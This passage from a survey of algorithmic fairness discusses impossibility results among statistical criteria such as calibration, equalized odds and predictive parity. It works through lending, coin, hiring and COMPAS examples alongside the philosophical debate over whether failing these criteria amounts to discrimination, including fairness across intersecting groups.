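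*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, accepts their conclusion that the impossibility results overstate the practical conflict, though it wrongly gives the number of data sets as 18. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) tested the effect of a tolerance by adjusting numerical predictions for white and non-white people so that the two groups' predictions had similar distributions. Allowing about half the original gap to remain recovered about 61% of the accuracy lost under exact parity. But exact parity had reduced the share of variation that the model explained by only 0.8 percentage points, from 58.2%, so there was little accuracy to recover.

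Small errors can also grow between one stage and the next. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. The resulting gap in predictive parity can be up to twice the largest error in the scores. To guarantee a gap of no more than five points, a bank using this method would need scores accurate to within 2.5 points in both groups, although the gaps measured in the paper were considerably smaller than the guaranteed maximum.

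A more ambitious idea is to change the base rates themselves. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together when people respond to how a system classifies them and the designer can adjust how much the classification matters to them. By Chouldechova's identity, this can happen only if the base rates become equal or one type of prediction has no errors, so the method changes the conditions of the theorem instead of refuting it. It helps only where people can change the outcome, so it could work for predicting loan repayment but not for diagnosing a disease.

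### Which exact criteria fit together

Near-equality isn't the only way to get more than one criterion. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, kept exact equality and asked which criteria can still hold together when base rates differ. They considered seven:

- demographic parity
- equal opportunity
- equal false positive rates
- predictive parity
- equal false omission rates, meaning that the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid is the same in each group
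- equal overall accuracy
- treatment equality, meaning that the ratio of false negatives to false positives is the same in each group

Defrance and De Bie treat each criterion as an equation linking two groups' results. Each group's results fill four cells, for true and false positives and negatives. Once the base rate is known, two of these numbers determine the other two, so two groups have four free numbers between them. Each criterion normally removes one of the four. Defrance and De Bie call a set of criteria possible if a whole range of results satisfies every equation for a range of unequal base rates.

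All 21 pairs of the seven criteria passed this test, as did 5 of the 35 sets of three, but no set of four did. Seven of the pairs are not part of any set of three that passed. These seven pairs and the five sets of three make up the 12 maximal sets, meaning that adding any other criterion to one of them makes it fail.

The bank can meet three criteria together, equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality, by using the earlier rule of lending to all the high scorers in B and a random 71% of those in A. In both groups, the bank then turns away three creditworthy people for every bad loan it makes. Any rule that meets the first two criteria also meets the third, because equal opportunity makes the ratio of false negatives to true positives the same in both groups, and predictive parity does the same for the ratio of false positives to true positives.

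Another triple combines equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates and equal overall accuracy. A group's accuracy is the average of the bank's success rates with people who would repay and people who would not, weighted by the number of each. When the proportion who would repay differs between groups, all three measures can be equal across groups only if the two success rates are the same. The bank would satisfy this triple if it judged 80% of each kind of applicant correctly in B, as it does in A.

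Even when a set of fairness criteria is possible to satisfy, the resulting classifier may be of little use. One of the five triples consists of demographic parity and both halves of equalized odds, which only a constant rule or a lottery can satisfy. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge this and note that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would call the combination incompatible. Other sets limit accuracy. If the bank wanted equal false positive rates and predictive parity, and made at least some bad loans, it could approve no more than 54% of the creditworthy people in A, even if it approved all of those in B.

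Adding more criteria would not rule out every violation either. Smola and Smola proved that if the features of two groups have different distributions, a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one, even when base rates are equal. But they count every difference between the groups' data as a possible violation. If people in A owned more umbrellas, the system would violate a criterion that compared umbrella ownership, though this would give nobody grounds to complain about their loan.

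### Weakening what a score has to mean

Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group and that it equal the share of people with that score who have the predicted property. In *On the Possibility of Testimonial Justice*, an article about judging people's credibility fairly, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) considered keeping only the first requirement. This weaker criterion, Predictive Equity, requires that people with the same score have the property equally often in every group. If 60% of those who score 0.5 repay in both group A and group B, the scores violate calibration but satisfy Predictive Equity.

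Predictive Equity can coexist with equalized odds, but the first example is not very encouraging because its system has all the information needed for perfect prediction. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) describes two groups with base rates of two thirds and one half. Everyone who has the property scores 0.8 and everyone who lacks it scores 0.75. Nielsen and Stewart count this as a non-trivial case because the scores are not 1 and 0, but a cut-off between the two scores would sort everyone correctly. Smola and Smola showed that the system must have this much information if, among people with the same outcome, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in both groups. Nielsen and Stewart say that for yes-or-no decisions, Predictive Equity adds only the possibility of a system that is wrong about everyone.

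Weakening a criterion does not always reduce the conflict. Base Rate Tracking is weaker than calibration because it lets a group's average score differ from its base rate, as long as the difference is the same in both groups. Yet it conflicts with equalized odds in exactly the same cases as calibration.

Nielsen and Stewart therefore proposed something weaker, which they call Spanning. A group's base rate must lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest score that anyone in the group receives. If a quarter of a group will reoffend but every member gets a score above 0.25, the system plainly exaggerates the group's risk, and Spanning rules this out. In one of their examples, an asterisk marks people who have the property:

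| Group | Scores | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0*, 1*, 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1*, 0*, 0, 0 | 1/2 |

Both base rates lie between 0 and 1, so Spanning holds. In each group, the system misses half of the people with the property and flags no one without it, so equalized odds holds too. The base rates are unequal and the predictions are imperfect, and calibrated scores could not satisfy equalized odds under those conditions.

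The lending example shows how little these weaker criteria may require. Suppose the bank leaves A's scores alone but changes every 0.8 in B to 0.992 and every 0.2 to 0.264. Creditworthy people now average 0.68 in both groups, and people who would default average 0.32 in both, which satisfies equalized odds in the sense that Nielsen and Stewart use for scores. Spanning holds because B's base rate of 0.35 lies between 0.264 and 0.992. Even Predictive Equity holds, because no score occurs in both groups and so there is nothing to compare.

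With a cut-off of 0.75, however, the bank still lends to exactly the same people and turns away 10 creditworthy applicants in A and 15 in B. The only change is that people with an 80% repayment rate now get a score of 0.992. The only loss is that the scores no longer match repayment rates, so a loan officer who took them at face value would badly overestimate how likely applicants in B are to repay.

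Nielsen and Stewart claim only that Spanning may be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient. They discuss the worry that someone could game it by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that nobody can also guarantee equalized odds without knowing who has the property. That is true of individual applicants, but the bank's relabelling needs only each group's past repayment figures. It would work about as well on new applicants as long as those figures stayed the same.

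### Choosing the tolerance

Part of a tolerance can be purely statistical. If chance could easily produce a gap of eight points in a small sample, an auditor shouldn't treat such a gap as proof that the bank's rule favours one group. More data would reduce this uncertainty. Deciding that a real gap of five points is acceptable is different, because more data would only confirm the gap.

It also matters whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Under the bank's five-point rule, 12% of the people in A who would default get loans, compared with 7% in B. That difference is within the tolerance, but A's rate is 1.7 times B's, not far below the ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica objected to in COMPAS. When an error is rare, a tolerance stated in percentage points is more lenient than one stated as a ratio.

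Taken literally, the five-point tolerance would permit the bank to exclude B. If the bank lent only to three high scorers in A, it would approve about 5% of creditworthy people in A and none in B, so each error rate would differ by no more than five points between the groups. Predictive parity would hold vacuously, because B would have no borrowers. An 80% rule for approval rates would prohibit this.

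Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with subject experts and the people affected. This at least stops a company from measuring its gap first and then declaring it small. Defrance and De Bie likewise treat the choice of criteria as an ethical decision that should not be settled by performance figures, although a heavy loss of accuracy may rule some options out. The tolerance should also depend on the stakes. If a million creditworthy people in one group apply to a lender, a gap of five percentage points means 50,000 more refusals than at the other group's rate. Most of those people might get a loan elsewhere, but a wrongly detained defendant has no such alternative.

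## Does failing a statistical criterion amount to discrimination?

The impossibility theorems show that a fallible but useful system must fail some statistical criteria when base rates differ. This makes discrimination unavoidable only if failing one of those criteria is a form of discrimination. Several philosophers have challenged the claim that it is by describing a system that seems to treat everyone fairly and showing that it still fails the criterion.

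### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) gives the best-known example. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. Each person then enters one of two rooms at random, and a predictor predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

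Suppose Room 1 contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room 2 contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
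| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
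| Number predicted heads ÷ number who get heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row is a proposed criterion, and the predictor fails all ten. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it passes only calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands heads 75% of the time in either room.

Hedden argues that the predictor is nonetheless perfectly fair. It ignores which room people are in and uses the one relevant fact, which is neither a proxy for the room nor an effect of it. No other method would predict better. Since a fair predictor must meet every necessary condition of fairness, none of the ten criteria it fails can be necessary for fairness.

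The arithmetic is correct and the inference is valid, so a critic has to either deny that the predictor is fair or limit what follows from its fairness. One could object that predictions about coins are fair only because nothing depends on them. Hedden replies that this concedes his point about predictions, and that if decisions cause the trouble, the decisions are unfair rather than the predictions. He adds that even if prizes depended on the predictions, no one would be worse off because of their room.

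Another objection is that nobody could suffer group discrimination by room in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, since rooms are not socially salient. But the example still works if 20 men and 20 women receive the coins at random and the men happen to get the Room 1 coins. Sex is socially salient, yet reading the labels still does not wrong any woman because of her sex.

The example depends on an extraordinary coincidence. If 40 people were randomly assigned to two rooms of 20, this exact split would occur about once in 138 billion tries. Hedden needs only one possible case, so this doesn't refute him. But an investigator who found such different groups in real data would suspect that group membership had influenced people's features. Hedden accepts that race and sex have such an influence and that room assignment does not. He also accepts that failing one of the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness,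 for example that a system relies on a proxy, but he claims that the failure is not itself the unfairness.

### Why people may not be coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the argument for coins but deny that it covers most real systems. A researcher can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but can't repeat a 50-year-old's next ten years to learn that person's chance of dying of cancer. The researcher has to follow, say, a thousand other 50-year-olds and assign the percentage who die of cancer to each new person as their risk.

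Viganò and colleagues call the first kind of probability individual-based and the second group-based. They argue that the difference matters morally because people have some claim to be treated as individuals, which group-based predictions override. A criterion such as equalized odds might therefore be necessary for group-based predictions, though it is unnecessary for coins. They compare this to a species with two kinds of whale, where finding a healthy red whale of one kind does not show that whales of the other kind can be healthy without being blue.

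Hertweck (2023) adds, in a summary of the paper also titled *People are not coins*, that other moral reasons, such as preventing a greater harm, can outweigh the claim to individual treatment. Predictions based on other people's data may then be permissible, but they still have to be fair, and statistical criteria can help ensure this.

This reply shows a gap in Hedden's argument but doesn't establish that any criterion fills it. Hedden also has a version without coins, in which an algorithm predicts loan defaults or reoffending and people are assigned to rooms at random. Suppose the 200 applicants in the lending example are randomly split between two rooms of 100, and 50 of the 75 high scorers end up in the same room. The bank would then approve 80% of the creditworthy people in that room and only 57% of those in the other, just as it does in groups A and B. Its scores come entirely from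 other people's records, yet no applicant has been wronged because of a room.

Viganò and colleagues could answer that the bank wrongs all 200 applicants a little by not treating them as individuals, and that it should at least spread this burden evenly. But they would have to explain why the burden must be even between groups when individuals bear it.

### Easy cases, hard cases and false positives

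The rooms have different error rates because they contain different mixtures of easy and hard cases. Most coins in Room 1 are fairly predictable, while every coin in Room 2 is close to 50–50. The mixture of applicants can change the bank's error rates in the same way. In group B, the bank approves 5 of the 65 people who would default, a false positive rate of 7.7%. If another 65 people from group B with no income and no prospect of repaying applied, the bank would refuse them all, and the rate would fall to 3.8% even though the bank treated the original applicants exactly as before.

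Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not a measure of unfairness. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves an A or a B, and 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct in both sections. A "false B" is a B given to a paper that deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
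| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| False Bs | 2 | 4 |
| False Bs as a share of papers that deserve an A | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to suffer this mistake as those in Section 1. Long agrees that Filbert can complain about his grade, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section. The same teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Long generalises this into an argument:

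1. A higher false positive rate in one group gives its members no reason to prefer belonging to another.
2. If an inequality gives people no such reason, it gives them no complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality does not make the procedure unfair.

The example depends on a B being equally reliable in both sections. Suppose instead that the teacher gives Bs to 80% of the papers that deserve them and to 10% of those that deserve an A, whichever section they come from. The false positive rates would be equal, but Bs would be right 80% of the time in Section 1 (8 of 10) and 94% of the time in Section 2 (16 of 17). For Long's numbers to arise from equal treatment, the A papers in Section 2 must look more like B papers than those in Section 1 do. That is quite possible, and if Filbert's paper was borderline, it would have been borderline in either section.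 But we can't tell from the figures alone whether this happened or the teacher was careless with Section 2.

Long also shows that equalising false positive rates can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a city gives money to defendants with a high risk of rearrest, and black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest than white defendants. A false positive is then someone who gets the money without needing it. To equalise false positive rates, the city would have to require a higher risk score of black defendants than of white ones.

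He goes too far in saying that a calibrated score with one cut-off always produces more false positives in the group with the higher base rate. Suppose half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of a second group scores 0.6 and half 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first group has a base rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. The second has a lower base rate, 40%, but a false positive rate of 33%, because its cases are harder to predict.

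### Hellman's defence of error ratios

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the moral importance of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). As Loi and Heitz summarise her argument, equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe, whereas fairness concerns how to act. A court that uses a risk score must decide how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Striking this balance differently for black and white defendants would be unfair, and the ratio of the two error rates may reveal that a court has done so.

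According to ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants, but only half the false negative rate for white defendants. The tool erred towards caution with black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants, which looks like exactly what Hellman has in mind.

However, the ratio can differ even when the balance is the same. The bank counts the loss on a bad loan as three times the profit on a good one, and it applies one cut-off to everyone. The false positive rate equals the false negative rate in A but is less than a fifth of the false negative rate in B. In the coin example, the ratios are 3 and 1. Hellman can accept these cases because, as Hedden notes, she treats a difference in ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof. The evidence is weak when base rates are known to differ, and an investigator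 who can see the scores and cut-offs can check directly whether the court used a different standard for each group.

Long and Hellman agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Long thinks a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it might misjudge, and he allows different cut-offs if mistakes are worse for one group. Pretrial detention, for instance, may do more damage in black communities. He also grants that a high false positive rate can itself make each further mistake more harmful, by removing many innocent people from the same neighbourhood. But he doesn't think unequal false positive rates justify different cut-offs without such a difference in harm.

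### When each criterion matters

Loi and Heitz argue that whether a criterion tracks discrimination depends on what people do with the scores. They test two cases against Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which normally requires that acts of the relevant type leave one group worse off.

In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy each film. A good film is worth 1 to them, a bad one is worth -1, and staying at home is worth 0, so each should watch a film only if the chance of enjoying it is above one half. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If a film scores 0.6 but Bob's real chance of enjoying it is 0.4, he watches it and loses 0.2 on average. Men make worse choices than women because the service gives them worse information, which Loi and Heitz count as discrimination.

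Equal error rates would not fix this. Men and women might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men might have had a 10% chance of enjoying each of those films and the women a 40% chance. A man would then lose 0.8 on average from each mistake, and a woman only 0.2.

In the other case, a judge labels prisoners high-risk or low-risk and denies parole to the high-risk ones. The only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If the error rates are the same for men and women, men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm. The labels may be less reliable for one sex, but neither sex is worse off, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination.

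They acknowledge that their verdict in the second case depends on whom the average covers. Suppose the judge wrongly detains 10% of the harmless people in each group, and 80% of the women but only 50% of the men are harmless. The expected harm is then equal for harmless women and harmless men, but across all prisoners it is higher for women, because 8% of them are wrongly detained compared with 5% of the men. Averaging over only the harmless people assumes that people who would reoffend have no claim to be counted, and this moral judgement can't be derived from statistics.

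### The job-market trilemma

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen compares COMPAS with ordinary hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, regardless of sex.

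| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

An audit that sent the committee identical applications under male and female names, like the French hiring test, would find no bias. Yet the verdict "qualified" is three times as reliable for men. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this a lack of calibration, though for a yes-or-no verdict it is a failure of predictive parity. He concludes that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

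1. Unequal reliability of this kind is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Unequal reliability is unfair bias in sentencing.

Giving up the first claim would mean saying that the committee is biased against men. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this hard to believe, because the men could make the same complaint even if the committee gave every man a few extra points for being male. By the standard of their complaint, the bonus would be too small as long as a man judged qualified was still more likely to be qualified than a woman judged qualified.

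The second claim rests mainly on the fact that attempts to find a relevant difference fail. A computer that reached exactly the same verdicts as the committee would be no less fair. Harm and benefit don't separate sentencing from hiring, since a shorter sentence is a benefit and a job may turn out badly. The state runs the courts, but it also hires people. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that this does not prove the claim, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who see a difference.

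He therefore rejects the third claim, using Long's own argument. An unqualified man might complain that a woman judged qualified is more likely than a man judged qualified to have been misjudged. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of passing would still have been 10%. The man has no reason to prefer being in the other group, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that unequal reliability is discriminatory in sentencing unless it merely reflects different base rates. In a later version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

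Hedden could accept much of this, since predictive parity is one of the ten criteria he rejects. The example becomes a problem for him once the committee has to give scores. If it ignores sex, the best score for everyone it judges qualified is 0.69, because 180 of those 260 people are actually qualified. To satisfy calibration within groups, it would have to give the men 0.84 and the women 0.27, even if their applications were identical.

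Hedden discusses a similar conflict in a footnote. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in one room had a coin with a bias of 0.1 and everyone in the other had 0.3, the predictor could be calibrated within each room only by using which room each person was in. He is inclined to say that fairness then permits using group membership. Lippert-Rasmussen draws the opposite lesson from the hiring case, where calibration requires treating applicants differently because of their sex. They disagree about whether a fair predictor may use group membership, and the original coin example can't settle this because the labels on its coins make the rooms irrelevant.

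### Fair application of an unfair rule

In *Just Machines*, Castro argues that all the standard criteria fail, including calibration. In one of his cases, a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence. More men than women are violent, so the system wrongly flags a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. That seems fair, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary offer that they can decline. In another case, the court refuses bail to high-risk defendants and equalises the false positive rates by flagging women at lower levels of risk. This system passes the test, but it refuses bail to more harmless women because of men's violence.

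His objection to calibration concerns what the system predicts. Suppose that 30% of both black and white defendants reoffend, but the police catch two thirds of the black reoffenders and one third of the white ones. A tool that predicts rearrest would be perfectly calibrated if it gave black defendants a score of 0.2 and white defendants 0.1. But it would be plainly unfair, because both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool that scored everyone 0.3 would be fairer, though it would fail a calibration test that used arrest records.

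But the corrected tool is perfectly calibrated for reoffending. So the case shows that calibration to the wrong outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, but it leaves open whether calibration to the right outcome is necessary. Long makes the same point when he says that a court is using a miscalibrated score if it treats COMPAS's predictions of rearrest as predictions of crime.

Castro's general diagnosis is more persuasive than this counterexample. He thinks the criteria measure only formal fairness, meaning the equal and impartial application of a rule. A court can use them to check whether it applies the rule "detain people who would be rearrested" evenly, but not whether the rule is just or adds to the burdens of people who are already worse off. He would keep the criteria as rough indicators. Unequal false positive rates in a calibrated system, for example, may reveal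 an inequality between the groups that the system is about to make worse.

### One procedural criterion?

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, takes nearly the opposite view and keeps a single statistical test. He argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable in every demographic group, which in practice means predictive parity for both positive and negative predictions. He treats all other questions as matters of distributive justice, including whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether too few women reach senior positions.

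Hinsch reaches this conclusion by asking how to measure someone's risk of an undeserved disadvantage. The false positive rate covers only people who lack the predicted property, but a bank does not know who they are when it decides. It does know how often its adverse predictions turn out to be wrong. Hinsch holds that a sound estimate of risk must use all the available evidence, including the prediction itself. He defended error rates in 2023 but now says he was mistaken.

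Sometimes the person concerned knows more than the decision-maker. An airline passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb, so for him the relevant risk is the false positive rate, which is how often the scanner flags innocent people. Hinsch answers that airport security cannot be required to always act on what passengers know about themselves. His point is a good reason not to base the decision on the false positive rate, but a weaker reason not to use it in an audit. Auditors examine past cases whose outcomes they know, so they can ask how innocent passengers were treated without expecting the guards to have known who was innocent.

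The coin example is a more direct problem for Hinsch, because the predictor's "heads" predictions are right 75% of the time in Room 1 and 60% in Room 2. No rule can do better than 60% in Room 2, since no coin there has a higher bias. The predictor could achieve parity while still predicting heads for everyone with a 0.75 coin only by also predicting heads for about four people in Room 1 whose coins land heads one time in eight. These predictions would be deliberately bad and would help nobody in Room 2. Hinsch does allow a range of tolerable differences, but a gap of 15 points would be hard to fit within that range.

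### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is not sufficient for fairness, even if it is necessary. The bank that scored everyone at their group's base rate was calibrated, but it lent to nobody in B.

A bank could do this less openly by scoring one group carefully and the other carelessly. Suppose it keeps its usual scores in A but gives everyone in B a score of 0.35, ignoring records that would identify 25 of them as good risks. Its scores are calibrated in both groups. With the usual cut-off of 0.75, it still makes 50 loans in A but none in B, and it can truthfully say that it applied one standard to everyone. Besides calibration, Long therefore asks for appropriate cut-offs and a procedure that does not expose people to more risk of error than necessary.

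Weaker versions of calibration leave even more room for abuse. The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks it is not enough for a score to mean the same thing in every group, so he proposed a further requirement, base rate tracking, under which gaps in average scores must match gaps in base rates. Suppose the bank replaced every 0.8 with 0.99 and every 0.2 with 0.01. People with the same score would still repay equally often in A and B. But the average scores would be 0.5 in A and 0.255 in B. That gap of about 25 points would make B look much worse than it is, since the real gap in repayment is 15 points.

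Hedden's predictor passes Eva's test, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies base rate tracking to COMPAS, which is harder because COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities. Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* connects base rate tracking with a well-known attempt to define fairness for individuals. Like calibration, however, base rate tracking is not sufficient for fairness, because the bank that scores everyone at their group's base rate passes it exactly.

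### What remains of the impossibility claim

The theorems would prove that discrimination is unavoidable only if two conflicting criteria were both necessary for the same decision. Hedden and Long keep only calibration, and Hinsch keeps only equal predictive values, so on their views the theorems reveal no conflict within fairness. Hinsch explicitly rejects the impossibility thesis. If Lippert-Rasmussen or Castro is right, neither of the conflicting criteria is strictly necessary, and little about discrimination follows from the theorems. Loi and Heitz allow each criterion to matter in some cases, but a dilemma would arise only if both mattered in the same case.

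Viganò and colleagues' position is the most compatible with the impossibility claim. If equalized odds were necessary whenever a system learns about people from other people's data, nearly every real classifier would have to satisfy it. The impossibility claim would then follow if calibration were also necessary, but they do not argue that it is. Similarly, Eva requires base rate tracking but not equalized odds, which conflicts with it.

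None of this shows that a useful system can be free of discrimination. Hedden's argument answers ten possible objections to a predictor, but it leaves others that can't be tested from a table of outcomes, such as the objection that the predictor uses proxies or neglects evidence about one group. It also leaves some problems to be fixed outside the predictor. Hedden compares a fair predictor with unjust effects to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city might do better to cut those drivers' taxes than to abandon the charge. But a bank or a court usually can't change the tax system, and Hedden accepts that it may then have good reason to alter a predictor that is fair in itself.

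Calibration can also still conflict with group-blindness. When the same recorded features predict different outcomes in different groups, as the committee's verdicts did for men and women, a system that ignores group membership will be miscalibrated. Anyone who thinks fairness requires both must then give up one, and better records can resolve the conflict only if they make group membership irrelevant to the prediction.

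## Can one system be unbiased towards every group?

Choosing a single statistical criterion, such as calibration, avoids the conflict between criteria but leaves open which groups it must hold for. A bank's applicants differ by race, sex, age, religion, disability, home town and many other traits. Stewart asked which systems could satisfy one criterion for every partition, or way of dividing up the population. For the criteria he studied, only a constant system or one that separates people perfectly can do so.

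### One criterion for every partition

Scores that are calibrated within groups for every partition of the population must be perfect predictions. To prove this, take any applicant, say Dana, and divide the population into Dana and everyone else. If Dana's score is 0.8, calibration requires 80% of the people in Dana's group with that score to repay. Dana is the only person in the group, so the share is either 100% or 0%. The score must therefore be 1 if Dana would repay and 0 if not. The same argument applies to every other applicant.

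Equalized odds, applied to scores, requires every group to have the same average score among people with the same outcome. Suppose two people would both repay a loan but have different scores. If one group contains the repayers with the highest score and the other contains everyone else, the average score among repayers differs between the groups. A system can therefore satisfy equalized odds for every possible grouping only if it gives the same score to everyone with the same outcome. Either everyone gets the same score, or the scores perfectly separate people who would repay from those who wouldn't, even if the only two scores are 0.75 and 0.8.

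A lottery passes this test if each person's score is their chance of getting a loan. But once the bank holds the draw, the winners and losers are also two groups, with approval rates of 100% and 0%.

Predictive Equity is weaker than calibration and requires only that a score indicate the same probability of an outcome in every group. If one group contains the applicants who would repay and the other those who would not, any score that occurs in both indicates certain repayment in the first and certain default in the second. Predictive Equity across these groups therefore requires that people with different outcomes never share a score.

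None of these proofs needs a second criterion or assumes that the base rates of two particular groups differ. A small tolerance hardly helps:

| Criterion, for every partition | Exact version | With a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else 0 | Everyone who would repay scores at least 0.95 and everyone else at most 0.05 |
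| Equalized odds | People with the same outcome have the same score | People with the same outcome have scores within 0.05 of one another |
| Predictive Equity | People with different outcomes never share a score | The same as the exact version |

If equalized odds has to hold only for partitions into two groups, Stewart's bound in the second row loosens to 0.1. The bank in the lending example is far from any of these bounds. Some people who score 0.2 would repay, so its scores are calibrated for every partition only with a tolerance of 0.8.

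### Groups that depend on the outcome

These proofs rely on groups that nobody would normally recognise. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They compare this to overfitting, which means treating accidents in a data set as real patterns. The misclassified people are not a socially salient group, and the bank can't identify them until it knows who repaid. Their worse treatment shows only that the bank makes mistakes.

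Calibration is much easier if the groups must be defined by recorded features. Suppose 80% of the people with the same record would repay, and the bank gives them all a score of 0.8. A group defined by recorded features includes either all of these people or none of them. If the bank scores every record this way, its scores will be calibrated for every such group over a large number of applicants, even though they are wrong about many individuals.

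Equalized odds is more restrictive when applied to every group. If some people with record X and some with record Y would repay, the criterion requires the same score for both records. The same is true if some people with each record would default. If even one record includes both people who would repay and people who would default, it shares an outcome with every other record, so everyone must get the same score. A useful but fallible system can therefore be calibrated for every group that its features define, but it cannot satisfy equalized odds for all of them.

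### Bias that appears only where groups overlap

Most people would settle for fairness by race and by sex. Stewart gives an example of seven people whose scores are calibrated for both but not for black women. Multiplying his numbers by 100, so that chance plays no part, gives these applicants:

| | Score 0 | Score 2/3 | Would repay, of those scoring 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0 | 200 | 100 (50%) |
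| White men | 100 | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Black women | 0 | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| White women | 0 | 200 | 100 (50%) |

Nobody who scores 0 would repay. Of the 300 men who score 2/3, 200 would repay, which matches their score exactly. The same is true of the 300 women, the 300 black applicants and the 300 white applicants with that score. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find nothing wrong. But all 100 black women would repay, and the bank would refuse all of them because their score of 2/3 is below its usual cut-off of 0.75.

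The scores also underestimate the white men who score 2/3, and they overestimate black men and white women. Stewart notes that the same error would favour black women if the scores predicted reoffending instead of repayment.

Equalized odds has the same weakness. In another of his examples, the scores are perfect for black men and white women but carry no information about black women and white men. The average errors still match by race and by sex.

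Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves all black men and all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally large, it approves half of each race and half of each sex. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party.

An exact balance of this kind is peculiar, since a system that excludes all black women must then exclude all white men as well. But a rule that tolerates some difference between groups, such as the 80% rule, doesn't require exact balance. Suppose an employer has 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 black men and 50 black women as applicants. It hires half of the white men, half of the white women, 45 of the black men and none of the black women. It has then hired 45% of black applicants and 50% of white applicants, and 45% of women and 54% of men, which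 satisfies the 80% rule for both race and sex.

### From small groups to larger ones

Fairness for the combinations does guarantee fairness for the broader groups. Suppose that 80% of black women and 80% of white women who score 0.8 would repay. Then 80% of all women who score 0.8 would repay, because the rate for all women is an average of those two rates. Stewart proves this for calibration, equalized odds and Predictive Equity, and for any number of partitions. Averaging also preserves tolerances, so if the repayment rate in every combination is within five points of the score, the rate for women as a whole is too.

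An auditor who can test black women, black men, white women and white men separately therefore gains nothing by also testing by race and by sex. But scores that would pass those two broader tests may fail the stricter one, which may be impossible to pass without perfect prediction.

Even the two broader tests can be impossible to pass together without perfect prediction. Stewart's smallest example has three people: a black man and a black woman who would repay, and a white man who would not. For the scores to be calibrated for sex, the woman must score 1, because she is the only woman. The men must score either 1 and 0, which is perfect prediction, or 1/2 each. If they score 1/2 each, the scores are not calibrated for race, because the only black person with that score would repay and the score is therefore too low for black people.

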